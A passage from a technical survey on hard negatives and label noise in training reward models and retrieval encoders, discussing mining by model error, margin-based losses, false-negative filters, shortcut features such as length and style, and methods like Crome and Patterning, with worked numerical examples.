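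### Negatives for individual reasoning steps

Process reward models need negatives for single steps as well as for complete responses. A step can be true but come at the wrong point in a solution. *Temporal lookahead*, the method in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), therefore uses a later step from the same solution as a negative for the current position. It expanded about 26,000 labelled pairs to roughly 220,000 without further human labels. The style barely changes, since both steps come from one solution. But the method produces false negatives when steps can come in either order. For example, if a problem asks for two independent sums, doing the second one first is not a mistake.

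*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a generator to write reasoning errors that fool a process reward model, while the reward model learns to detect them. A solver guided by the resulting model was on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than one guided by the strongest existing process reward model, and 5.3 points more accurate on tasks outside the training distribution. The gain on those tasks is encouraging, but they may contain the same kinds of error as the training tasks.

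Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, use negatives earlier in the process, to label the steps. They measure how much a step $s$ changes a language model's probability of giving the correct final answer $A$, then subtract the average change for $M$ wrong answers $\tilde{A}_m$:

$$\log\frac{p(A \mid q,s)}{p(A \mid q)} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q,s)}{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q)}$$

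where $q$ is the question. In the jacket problem, suppose the language model initially gives the correct £36 and the wrong £35 a probability of 0.20 each.

| Step | Probability of £36 afterwards | Probability of £35 afterwards | Correct-answer term alone | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The second discount applies to the £40." | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 2.48 |
| "Now apply the second discount." | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0 |
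| "The second discount applies to the original £50." | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.22 | −0.88 |

The correct-answer term credits all three steps because each makes a final answer of £36 more likely. Subtracting the change for £35 removes the vague step's credit and penalises the wrong step.

Lee and colleagues sampled four wrong answers per problem from the labelling model. When a problem was so easy that the model kept answering correctly, they made wrong answers by rule, such as reversing a sign. They then labelled 80,000 solutions and trained a 4-billion-parameter process reward model. Labelling took 84% less time than with the usual Monte Carlo method, which continues the solution several times from each step and counts how often it reaches the right answer.

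The ablation tests each half of the formula. The first results column gives the probability that a correct step scores above an incorrect one. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution. The last column gives maths accuracy when the model picks the best of eight solutions.

| Labels based on | Correct step scores higher | ProcessBench F1 | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
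| Correct answer only | 0.419 | 15.5 | 41.6 |
| Wrong answers only | 0.725 | 24.7 | 40.8 |
| Both | 0.765 | 39.5 | 50.4 |

Without negatives, the trained model ranked steps worse than chance. In the same paper's main comparison, the full method scores 34.6 on ProcessBench and 48.2 on MATH500, so the exact size of these gains is uncertain. The number of negatives mattered much less than having any. Using one, two or four changed the results by only a few points, and one gave the best maths accuracy. Lee and colleagues suggest that averaging over more wrong answers mixes easy negatives with the hardest one. That explanation only works if the single sampled answer is hard, which random sampling does not ensure.

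The benefit of negatives extended to some new subject matter. On MMLU-STEM, a set of science and maths questions outside the training data, best-of-eight accuracy was 71.5% with labels based on the correct answer alone and 75.7% with both terms. The full method also beat Monte Carlo labelling by 4.3 to 6.7 points on three logic tests, but those comparisons change the whole labelling method, so they don't show how much the negatives contributed. None of the tests withheld a type of reasoning error from training to check whether the model could detect it.

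## Checking the labels of hard pairs

A hard negative improves a reward model only if it really is worse than the chosen response, and people mislabel close pairs most often. If annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, they reverse the label on a pair with a true margin of 2 about 12% of the time, since $\sigma(-2) = 0.119$. At a true margin of 0.2, the rate is 45%, which is close to chance.

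Mining by model error also raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose 10% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, and the current model ranks 90% of pairs correctly, whether or not the label is correct. The label is wrong and the model is right in 9% of pairs, and the reverse is true in another 9%. A developer who collects every pair where the model disagrees with the label therefore gets a set with 50% wrong labels, five times the rate in the full dataset.

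Improving the model makes this worse, because it leaves fewer real errors to find among the same number of wrong labels.

| Pairs the model ranks correctly | Wrong labels among the pairs it seems to misrank |
|---|---|
| 80% | 31% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 68% |
| 99% | 92% |

The table assumes that the model's errors and the labelling errors are independent, but the 50% figure doesn't need that assumption. If $b$ is the share of pairs on which both are wrong, then only the model is wrong on $0.1 - b$ of the data and only the label is wrong on $0.1 - b$, so the two shares are always equal. When $b$ is large, mining by disagreement misses many mislabelled pairs because the model agrees with the wrong label. This can happen if annotators and the model both overrate long answers.

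### Reversed labels, ties and differences in values

A doubtful label can have three causes. The first is a plain mistake. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asked how to study efficiently for a test. The label favoured "That's a tough one." over a paragraph of sensible advice.

In another of their examples, a user wanted help with an outdoor running routine. One response asked what kind of running the user was interested in, and the other asked what kind of program the user wanted. The two responses are tied, so labeling either one as better would be arbitrary.

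People can also disagree because they value different things. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a poem, and one response is frank while the other is gentle. Half the annotators might prefer the frank response and half the gentle one, and each of them might make the same choice a week later.

If the label is a mistake, a developer can flip it. If the two responses are tied, the developer can drop the pair or train towards a probability of 0.5. For the poem, where people's values differ, 0.5 would be the correct average but would match nobody's opinion, so it would be better to record who preferred which response or write down which standard the reward model should follow. A single label can't show which of the three cases applies, but having several people each label the pair more than once can. Each person's answers vary on a tie, but when values differ, they stay the same and disagree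 with other people's.

### When wrong labels do no harm

Noisy labels don't necessarily mislead a reward model. If annotators prefer the better response with probability $p = \sigma(m^*)$, where $m^*$ is the true margin, the expected loss at a predicted margin $m$ is

$$-p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m)$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(m) - p$, which is zero exactly when $m = m^*$. The model learns how close the pair is from the reversed labels. At a true margin of 0.2, about 55 of 100 labels favour the better response and 45 the other, and training on all 100 gives a margin of 0.2. If a developer deleted the 45 reversed labels, training would keep pushing the margin up without limit.

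This result holds only if the Bradley-Terry formula describes how people choose and a pair's chance of entering the training set doesn't depend on which response was labeled better.

Careless labelling breaks the first condition, though the effect can be mild. If 10% of labels flip at random, regardless of how clear the pair is, a true margin of 3 shrinks to a learned margin of 1.83, but the better response still scores higher. The condition also fails when the population is divided over values, because no single score can represent both groups.

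Mining by misranking breaks the second condition, because it selects a pair precisely when the label contradicts the model. Suppose the model already ranks a pair correctly, and mining makes each contradicting label count $k$ times. The odds in favour of the better response fall by a factor of $k$, so the best-fitting margin becomes

$$m^* - \log k$$

With a true margin of 1, doubling the number of labels that contradict the true ranking reduces the learned margin to 0.31, and tripling it reduces the margin to −0.10, which reverses the ranking. Selecting pairs with nearly equal scores, without looking at their labels, doesn't cause this bias. But selection is no longer independent of the labels if a developer assumes that an unjudged response is worse, because no annotator had the chance to prefer it.

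### Preference strength

In an early systematic study of doubtful labels, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, each with the training pairs in a different random order. They defined a pair's preference strength as its average margin across the ten models. The strength was −5.86 for the study-advice pair, 0.003 for the running pair, and 9.16 for a pair in which the chosen response refused to reveal a singer's home address and the rejected one supplied it.

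About a quarter of the training pairs had negative strength, even though the models had trained on those labels. That share is plausible, because annotators agreed 63% of the time on this data, which is the rate expected from two independent judges who each mislabel about 25% of pairs.

GPT-4 then relabelled the validation set, which the researchers had sorted by strength into groups of 500. It agreed with 95.6% of the original labels in the strongest group, 54.4% near zero and 16.4% in the weakest group. A developer who mined the worst-ranked pairs from this dataset would therefore start with a group in which GPT-4 rejected about five out of six labels. A gap this large is hard to explain by GPT-4's errors or by preferences it may share with the reward models.

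The researchers also divided the training data into tenths by strength and trained a separate reward model on each. Models trained on the weakest two tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two scored about 50%. Models trained on the remaining tenths did much better, although the strongest tenth didn't produce the best one.

They tried three remedies:

- **Label flipping** reversed the labels in the weakest two tenths. Models trained on those pairs then improved on the validation set, so the pairs contained usable information.
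- **Soft labels** replace a certain label with a probability. The loss becomes $-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(m) - \alpha\log\sigma(-m)$, where $\alpha$ is the assumed chance that the label is wrong. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.2 and rises beyond it. This helped most with the strongest pairs, on which ordinary training quickly drove the loss to zero and the model learned superficial patterns.
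- **Adaptive margins** require a larger score gap on pairs with a strong preference and a smaller one on similar pairs. The loss is $-\log\sigma(m - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the pair's preference strength. (The paper prints $\mu$ outside the sigmoid, where it would have no effect on the gradient.)

If $\mu$ can be negative, an adaptive margin should also reduce the influence of reversed labels. If the two responses in the study-advice pair had equal scores, the pair's error factor would be 0.003 instead of 0.5, so it would barely affect the model. In the full training runs, however, adaptive margins alone didn't prevent overfitting to noise.

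Wang and colleagues could see the overfitting only because they used three validation sets: the original one, the same pairs with GPT-4's labels, and the pairs on which both labels agreed. The ordinary loss and the adaptive margin did best on the original set, where they peaked at around 4,500 steps, but their accuracy fluctuated on the other two. Methods that also flipped or softened doubtful labels were stable on all three and better overall. A validation set with the same labelling errors as the training set can therefore make the worse model look better.

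### Larger or smaller gaps on hard pairs

Later methods differ in which pairs they assign a larger required gap, $\mu$. When the two responses' scores are tied, raising $\mu$ from 0 to 1 raises the error factor from 0.5 to 0.73, which gives the pair more influence on training. This helps when the label is right but increases the damage from a wrong one.

Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) used both approaches in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*. In one experiment, GPT-4 graded how much better each chosen response was on a four-level scale, and training required a smaller reward gap for close pairs. Accuracy rose from 60.8% to 61.7% on Anthropic's test data and from 64.3% to 65.6% on pairs that GPT-4 had annotated. Their proposed method, which needs no grades, instead adds the batch's average margin to the required gap for pairs whose margin is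 below that average. A misranked pair with a wrong label therefore also gets a larger required gap.

*APLOT* also requires a larger gap on hard pairs. It compares every chosen response in a batch with every rejected one and gives each combination a penalty, which is higher when the two are similar or when the model doesn't score the chosen one clearly higher. It then uses optimal transport to match the whole set of chosen responses to the whole set of rejected ones with the lowest total penalty. A pair's required gap comes from the penalties of its matches. This matching tends to avoid high-penalty combinations, including a chosen response and its own close negative, so the gap only loosely reflects that pair's difficulty.

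*APLOT* reports a RewardBench average of 74.1 with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 40,000 training pairs, compared with 64.5 for the ordinary loss. The baseline figure comes from an earlier paper rather than a matched run. Most of the improvement was in Safety, which rose from 59.9 to 80.8, while Chat Hard rose from 37.3 to 42.5. In a test with 20% label noise, the method averaged 76.2% on three other test sets, compared with 72.4% for the ordinary loss, 74.0% for a fixed margin and 75.2% for another regularized loss. However, the test added noise at random, whereas real labelling errors cluster in close pairs, where the method aims to apply its largest margins.

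Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, require a smaller gap on hard pairs. Annotators compare two preferences and say which is stronger. They might say, for example, that refusing to give out a home address beats supplying it by more than one question about running beats another. The loss is then

$$-\log \sigma\big(m_s - \mathrm{sg}(m_w)\big)$$

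where $m_s$ and $m_w$ are the margins of the stronger and weaker preferences. The stop-gradient $\mathrm{sg}$ is necessary because the model could otherwise reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

Chittepu and colleagues tested this on policies trained with DPO, using the policies' log ratios as scores, rather than on separate reward models. They built the comparisons in two ways from UltraFeedback, a dataset with numerical quality scores. One version used every preference as the stronger one equally often. The other paired preferences at random, which gives close pairs little training because a preference weaker than 90% of the others is the stronger one in only about a tenth of its comparisons.

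| Training method | UltraFeedback test accuracy | Chat Hard | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2 | 64.5 | 75.5 |
| Every preference equally often | 80.0 | 59.6 | 76.7 |
| Random pairs of preferences | 71.1 | 62.5 | 78.9 |

Giving close pairs equal weight raised test accuracy by almost nine points, mostly because the reward model got more weak preferences right, though it got fewer strong ones right. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that it overfit to noisy weak preferences. But purely random errors can't explain the gain, because no model can predict random errors in held-out labels. The reward model must have learned a pattern in how the language models that scored UltraFeedback separate close answers. The drop in the Chat Hard score suggests that this pattern partly reflects biases in their scoring rather than the quality of the answers.

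When GPT-4.1-mini supplied the comparisons for 5,000 preferences, most of the gain in discrimination disappeared. Accuracy was 63.0%, against 62.8% for ordinary DPO, and the RewardBench average was 73.6, against 73.1 for ordinary DPO.

*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also requires a smaller gap in reward between the two responses when a pair is doubtful. Its reward models judge chatbots playing characters, such as those from the manga *Naruto*, a task on which annotators often disagree. The required gap is the language-modelling loss on the rejected response minus the loss on the chosen one. It is large when the model assigns the chosen response a much higher probability, and small or negative otherwise. Training also includes an ordinary language-modelling loss so that the model can still write in character.

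Agreement with human labels on knowledge of the character was 56.5% with the Bradley-Terry loss, 65.0% with the adaptive gap, and 68.6% when the language-modelling loss was added. The paper's headline gain of 13 points also includes the effect of extra training data that the model selected. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller gains of 2.95% on general tasks and 4.85% on role-play.

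Papers on both approaches report gains, but they use different base models, data and baselines, so the results don't show which is better. The reliability of the labels is a more useful basis for choosing between them. A larger gap makes sense for negatives verified by a unit test or a known answer, and a smaller one for close human preferences that nobody has checked.

### The 95% filter from retrieval

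This problem is more severe for retrieval models, which find passages relevant to a query. Annotators usually mark one or two relevant passages per query, and training treats the rest of the collection as negatives. *NV-Retriever* (Moreira, Osmulski and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that about 70% of the top-ranked supposed negatives in MS MARCO, a large question-answering dataset, were relevant. Repeated training on such passages pushes the model away from relevant content (*ARHN*, 2026).

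Moreira and colleagues remove likely false negatives with a threshold. A separate teacher model scores the passages, and a negative $n$ stays only if

$$s(q,n) < 0.95 \, s(q,p)$$

where $s$ is the teacher's score for a passage, $q$ is the query and $p$ is the known relevant passage. Older filters skipped a fixed number of top results or used the same score limit for every query. The relative threshold adapts to each query, and 95% worked best in their comparison. *NV-Embed* (2024) adopted the same setting, and Moreira, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron ColEmbed V2*, still use it to find images of document pages.

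This filter would remove many of the most useful pairs if it were applied to preference data using the reward model's own scores. In the example about the number of chambers in the heart, the chosen answer scored 2.0, so the cutoff would be 1.9.

| Rejected response | Score | Filter | Actual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Doctors disagree, and the number changes with age." | 1.9 | dropped | wrong |
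| Formatted page that puts the number at three | 3.1 | dropped | wrong |
| "Four." | 0.6 | kept | correct |
| "The human heart has five chambers…" | −0.5 | kept | wrong |

The filter drops the two wrong answers that the model overrates and keeps the only correct one. If the chosen response has a positive score, the filter removes every misranked pair, whether the label or the model is wrong.

A percentage cutoff also makes little sense for reward scores, which have no fixed zero. If the chosen response scores −2, a 95% cutoff is −1.9, and a negative that scores −1.95 passes even though it outranks the chosen response. Requiring a fixed difference, which Moreira and colleagues also tested for retrieval, solves this problem but still removes all misranked pairs. A developer could apply a threshold to the scores of an independent judge, which would serve as the teacher model.

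In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise the 95% rule for ignoring differences between individual examples. They used GPT-4o-mini to look for false negatives and GPT-4o to recheck the examples it flagged. By the counts in their table, 67% of MS MARCO training examples contained at least one false negative, although their text gives 56%. They then compared three remedies using a standard score for the ranking of the top ten results.

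| Treatment of false negatives | E5, a small retrieval model | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.508 | 0.504 |
| Drop the whole training example | 0.506 | not reported |
| Drop only the false negative | 0.511 | 0.502 |
| Relabel it as relevant | 0.515 | 0.518 |

Relabelling was best for both models, though the differences were small, and dropping the false negatives barely helped. The equivalent for reward models would be to pair a false negative, as the chosen response, with a clearly worse one.

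### Relabelling a sample by margin band

Before using a set of mined pairs, a developer can estimate how many labels are wrong at each level of difficulty:

1. Split the data in half, train a reward model on each half, and use it to score the other half. A model that has trained on a wrong label may have learned to agree with it.
2. Sort the pairs into bands by margin, counting the margin as negative when the model contradicts the label.
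3. Draw about 200 pairs at random from each band and have new judges label them, without showing them the old label. The judges should see the responses in random order and be able to call a tie. At 50% agreement, 200 pairs give a standard error of 3.5 points.
4. Have several people judge some of the pairs, and have each of them repeat a few, to separate ties from differences in values.

If a language model does the relabelling, its own error rate matters. Thakur and colleagues compared their two judges with human assessors on 670 random pairs. On Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, GPT-4o scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o-mini. If the judge makes mistakes at a rate $\epsilon$, independently of the original errors, and disagrees with a share $d$ of the old labels, the share of wrong labels is

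$$e = \frac{d - \epsilon}{1 - 2\epsilon}$$

A judge that is wrong 10% of the time and disagrees with 30% of the labels therefore implies that 25% of them are wrong.

Invented results show how the decisions might look.

| Margin | Old label confirmed | Opposite preferred | Tie | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 91% | 5% | 4% | keep |
| 0.3 to 1 | 68% | 19% | 13% | soften, with $\alpha$ about 0.25 |
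| −0.3 to 0.3 | 39% | 36% | 25% | drop, or train towards 0.5 |
| Below −0.3 | 30% | 61% | 9% | relabel every pair |

When the reward model scores both responses equally, the average gradient towards the correct ranking is proportional to $1 - 2e$, where $e$ is the fraction of wrong labels. Data with 25% wrong labels therefore has half the effect of clean data. At 45% it has a tenth, so dropping those pairs loses little. The value of $\alpha$ in the second row counts each tie as half an error.

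The bottom band needs the most work, but it also contains the errors that mining is meant to find. Flipping every label there would be right twice as often as wrong, but it would reverse the correct labels on the 30% of pairs where the model is mistaken. After relabelling the band, the developer should train on every pair with its new label. Keeping only the pairs whose old label the judges confirmed would bring back the sampling bias, because every remaining label would contradict the model.

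## Detecting and preventing the learning of surface features

Even when hard pairs are labeled correctly, a reward model may learn little about quality from them if length, formatting, authorship or some other surface feature separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones. The model can use that feature as a shortcut. Written and mined negatives create this problem in different ways.

A negative written for training carries the style of whatever produced it. Suppose a developer takes 1,000 good answers, has a language model insert one error into each, and labels the edited versions as rejected. If the editing model also tends to expand contractions, turning "isn't" into "is not", a lack of contractions predicts the label in most pairs. A reward model can then rank those pairs correctly without checking any facts, and may later give lower scores to good answers that contain no contractions.

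Mining can reverse a bias that the model already has. Suppose the chosen response is longer in 600 of 1,000 pairs, and a reward model scores by length alone. It misranks the other 400 pairs, where the rejected response is longer. Training only on those 400 pairs teaches it to prefer shorter responses. It would then rank every mined pair correctly but only 400 of the original 1,000, down from 600.

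Mixing the errors with the original data helps, but it can easily overcorrect. Counting each error twice lowers the best-fitting margin by $\log 2$, as it does with mined labelling errors. If length is the only feature, the margin in favour of the longer response falls from 0.41 to −0.29, which reverses the preference.

The numbers in this example are realistic. *Patterning in Practice*, by Wang and colleagues, cites earlier findings that the chosen response is longer in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets. The team also produced a reversed length bias in a real reward model, built on Gemma 2 9B, by giving less weight to training pairs with a longer chosen response and more to pairs with a longer rejected one. Accuracy rose from about 42% to 72.0% on RM-Bench's hard split, where the wrong answer has the richer style, but fell from about 88% to 46.3% on the easy split, where the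 correct answer does. The RewardBench 2 score dropped by 9.4 points. This treatment was harsher than mining because the formula gave many pairs a negative weight, which in this method swaps their chosen and rejected labels.

### Whether harder tasks remove shortcuts

*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) tested whether harder negatives remove the shortcuts that easy negatives may allow. The images each combined one colour, one shape and one texture, with ten options for each. The researchers trained a network to match two altered versions of the same image and tell them apart from other images. They then measured how well a linear classifier could predict each feature from the network's vectors.

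When the task was easy, the vectors encoded colour well but shape and texture poorly. Making the task harder, by lowering the temperature or by sampling negatives that looked more like the example, improved the encoding of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. Harder negatives had mostly changed which features the vectors neglected.

The training loss did not reveal the problem. Among 33 networks with different settings, those with a lower loss made fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. On a second set of images, with handwritten digits pasted over photographs, networks with a lower loss recognised the digit better but the photographed object worse.

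Robinson and colleagues also proved two results about an idealised version of the loss with unlimited negatives. First, a network that ignores a feature can reach the same minimum loss as one that separates all the feature's values. Second, if the positive and negative examples all share the same value of a feature, every network that minimises the loss ignores that feature. This explains the exchange, because a negative is hard when it matches the example on the features that the network already uses. Training heavily on such negatives holds those features constant, and the network stops encoding them.

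The paper's remedy, implicit feature modification, shifts the vectors during training to hide the features that currently separate the positive from the negatives. If the example's vector has length 1 and the allowed shift is $\varepsilon$, the worst shift lowers the positive's similarity by $\varepsilon$ and raises each negative's by $\varepsilon$. The network trains on both the shifted and the original vectors. The paper reports that the network neglects features less and performs better on vision and medical imaging tasks.

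The remedy would help a reward model less. If the score layer $w$ is linear, shifting each of the two responses' vectors by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction reduces the margin by $2\varepsilon\|w\|$, whatever the responses contain. The remedy would therefore act like a larger required gap between the scores and would not target surface features specifically.

### Generated negatives in a retrieval model

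*When Hard Negatives Hurt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures in detail a retrieval shortcut based on the source of the text. The researchers took 2,000 queries from a Chinese translation of MS MARCO, each with one relevant passage, 15 mined negatives and three negatives written by a language model. They converted all the texts into vectors with an existing encoder and clustered the vectors. About 24% of the generated negatives fell into clusters that contained only generated negatives, while no cluster contained only queries, only relevant passages or only mined negatives.

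The isolated negatives were more often generic background text or off-topic passages, while the generated negatives that mixed with the other texts more often changed a specific detail, such as the person or date the query asked about.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a retrieval model with 0.6 billion parameters on both mined and generated negatives, using a contrastive loss. They tracked the probability that the loss assigned to each negative, which sets its share of the gradient on the scores. On average, a generated negative had 1.34 times the probability of a mined one at the start of training, but only 0.0046 times by the last reported checkpoint. By then, the model could recognise the generated negatives so easily that they had almost no influence on the scores.

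The paper also argues that these negatives misdirected training. It reports that the size of their gradient relative to that of mined negatives rose from 0.91 to 1.42 as their probability fell sharply. Those two trends are hard to reconcile, because under the standard loss the gradient with respect to a negative's score is proportional to that negative's probability. The retrieval scores in the table are better evidence of harm. They are averages over four datasets of NDCG@10, which measures how well a model ranks the top ten results.

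| Negatives used in training | Average NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Random passages | 62.81 |
| Mined | 64.65 |
| Generated only | 1.71 |
| Mined and generated | 63.05 |
| Mined and generated, with the repair | 66.55 |

Adding generated negatives to mined ones lowered the score on three of the four datasets, by 0.5 to 3.6 points. Training on generated negatives alone left the model almost unable to retrieve anything, presumably because it learned to reject machine-written text and learned little about relevance.

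The fix, called CausalNeg, changes both how negatives are written and how the model trains on them. A language model lists the requirements that make the relevant passage a good answer, then writes a passage that fails one of them, in the style of real passages from the collection. During training, an extra loss term spreads out the generated negatives' similarity scores and keeps their combined probability close to their share of all negatives. With the new writing method, only 3% of generated negatives fell into clusters of their own.

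The full repair scored 1.90 points above mined negatives alone, about as much as mined negatives gained over random ones. On TriviaQA, mined negatives alone scored 56.75. The new writing method raised the score to 57.61, and the additional loss term raised it to 57.11 when used with the old generated negatives. Using both changes together raised it to 59.02.

### When reward models face the same risk

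In this experiment, the relevant passages and mined negatives came from an existing collection, and a language model wrote only negatives, so its style was a reliable sign that a passage was irrelevant. In preference data, language models often write both responses, so a source shortcut can arise only if one source supplies more of the rejected responses than the chosen ones, its style is recognisable, and recognising that style is easier than judging the difference in quality. The last condition is likely to hold when the only real difference is a subtle factual error.

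The harm also depends on the loss. In retrieval, the 18 negatives shared one denominator, so generated negatives could reduce the influence of mined ones. A reward model's Bradley-Terry loss has a separate term for each pair, so the damage would come later, during RLHF, when one policy writes all the responses being scored and a cue that distinguishes two authors no longer helps.

There is some evidence that reward models learn surface features. One part of the Skywork data, Magpie Ultra, takes its chosen responses from a model trained to follow instructions and its rejected responses from a base model. Wang and colleagues estimated that these pairs mostly improved results on RM-Bench but tended to help more on the easy split than on the normal or hard one. This may be because the pairs partly taught the reward model to recognise the instruction-trained model's richer style, although other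 differences between the two sources could produce the same pattern.

### Tie labels for irrelevant differences

Developers can also train a reward model on pairs that differ in style but deserve equal scores. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* introduces a method called Crome, which combines these ties with its minimal edits. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, selects qualities to edit, such as accuracy or clarity, then makes good answers worse and weaker answers better. Because rewritten text appears among both the chosen and the rejected responses, the rewriting model's style is a less reliable guide to the label.

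Crome creates tied pairs by placing two answers under an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so neither deserves a higher score for being longer or better formatted. Tied pairs use the soft-label loss with $\alpha = 0.5$, which is lowest when the two scores are equal, so if an answer with bullet points scores above a plain one, training reduces the gap. The paper prints an extra minus sign in front of this term, which would push the scores apart. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which surface features the model rewards.

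Crome keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about. This is mining by model error, so developers should check after filtering that rewritten text still appears among both the preferred and the rejected responses.

The main experiments used the UltraFeedback dataset. The table shows RewardBench scores for models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The three numbers in each cell are for ordinary training, RRM (which adds comparisons with responses to other prompts) and Crome.

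| Base model | Average | Chat Hard | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.1, 83.5, 85.5 | 58.9, 69.2, 65.8 | 69.3, 73.1, 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7, 78.2, 80.8 | 46.3, 59.7, 58.7 | 68.0, 72.4, 78.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.5, 67.0, 72.5 | 38.3, 49.3, 53.6 | 50.2, 50.1, 60.0 |

Crome's highest average, 87.8, came from a Gemma-2-9B model that compares two responses directly instead of scoring each one. With that design, RRM reached 82.5 and ordinary training 81.2. On Chat Hard, Crome scored below RRM in three of the six combinations of design and base model. Chat Hard contains polished wrong answers, so Crome should have shown a clear gain there if it had removed a preference for polish. The larger gains in Safety suggest that the quality edits also taught the models something about content.

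*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* also tested the models on reWordBench, which changes the wording or presentation of benchmark items without changing their meaning. The direct-comparison version of Crome on Gemma-2-9B lost 19.8% of its accuracy under these changes, and RRM lost 21.5%. Crome was considerably more accurate than RRM on the altered text, but much of that gap was already present on the original text.

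A model could learn to give equal scores whenever the responses don't fit the question, yet still reward bullet points when they do. The ablation somewhat eases this concern, because every version with ties was more robust than the version with quality edits alone. But as Wang and colleagues point out, the paper does not report results on RM-Bench, which varies length and formatting directly. The paper's theoretical guarantee also assumes that changing a quality does not change surface features, which is false whenever a clearer answer is also longer.

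### Reweighting the existing pairs

Patterning, the method in *Patterning in Practice*, reweights the existing training pairs rather than adding new ones. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on 74,508 Skywork pairs, then sampled many slightly different versions of it by adding noise to its parameters during further training. For each version, they recorded the loss on each training pair and on RM-Bench's three splits. If versions with a lower loss on a training pair also tend to have a lower loss on the hard split, giving that pair more weight should improve the score on that split.

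They collected these relationships in a matrix $\hat{\chi}$, whose entries are the negative covariances between each split's loss and each pair's loss, measured relative to the average training loss. The weight of pair $j$ is then

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\hat{\chi}^{\dagger} d\mu)_j$$

where $d\mu$ is the desired change in the benchmark losses, $\hat{\chi}^{\dagger}$ is the matrix's pseudo-inverse, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The simpler of two targets asked for a higher loss on the easy split and a lower one on the normal and hard splits. The other set separate targets for five kinds of prompt. Both gave some pairs negative weights, so the researchers swapped the labels of 5.3% of pairs for the simple target and 18.1% for the detailed one. The scores are averages over five training runs.

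| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Simple target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Detailed target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

The simple target raised the hard score by 14.2 points, with a standard error of 1.2, and lowered the easy score by 14.0. The normal score, for which both answers have the same style, fell slightly. The reward model therefore relied less on style but was no better at judging content.

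The averages also combine three different outcomes. On chat prompts, the easy and hard scores were almost equal, at 65.5 and 65.9, so a richer style no longer gave an advantage. On code, the hard score barely moved, from 29.1 to 29.4. On safety prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, the bias reversed, with the easy score falling from 96.3 to 52.2 and the hard score rising from 74.9 to 89.1.

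Wang and colleagues traced most of that reversal to 2,112 training pairs in which a helpful answer beat a refusal and was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, and 27.3% of them had their labels swapped, so the model was learning to prefer some unnecessary refusals. When they reset these pairs to a weight of 1 and retrained, the drop on the easy split shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the overall gain on the hard split remained. The detailed target avoided the collapse without this correction, but it lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simple target.

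The gains on RM-Bench are not independent evidence, because the researchers used the same benchmark to determine the weights. They also looked at RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. Estimating the relationships took about 2,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia B200 chips. The resulting weights for the simple target could be reused within the Gemma 2 family, where they raised the hard score by 16.0 points for a 2-billion-parameter model and 13.6 for a 27-billion-parameter one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was only 2.8 points. SteerRM, a method that suppresses formatting features inside a trained reward model, needs no retraining and raised one model's hard score by 10.3 points in its main tests.

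### Adding hard positives

A hard negative is a bad example that looks good on the surface, and a hard positive is a good example that looks bad. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested the two separately and together when training a text encoder, not a reward model, to place a person's written opinion closer to statements the person would agree with. Existing encoders rely heavily on wording and can place "It should be legal" closer to "It should be illegal" than to a paraphrase of the same view.

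For each opinion, GPT-4o wrote a hard positive that expressed the same view in different words and a hard negative that reversed the view but kept much of the wording. It also wrote an easy positive with nearly the same wording as the opinion and an easy negative with different wording. The researchers trained on each combination of positive and negative with a Bradley-Terry loss. In the table, word overlap runs from 0 to 1, "natural data" is accuracy at predicting people's preferences in 11 datasets from online deliberations, and "hard tests" is accuracy on new examples with both a hard positive and a hard negative.

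| Training examples | Positive's word overlap | Negative's word overlap | Natural data | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hard | 0.12 | 0.70 | 68.5% | 79.9% |
| Hard negatives only | 0.91 | 0.70 | 66.8% | 78.9% |
| Hard positives only | 0.12 | 0.12 | 66.0% | 74.1% |
| Neither | 0.91 | 0.12 | 64.3% | 71.1% |
| No additional training | – | – | 65.2% | 48.3% |

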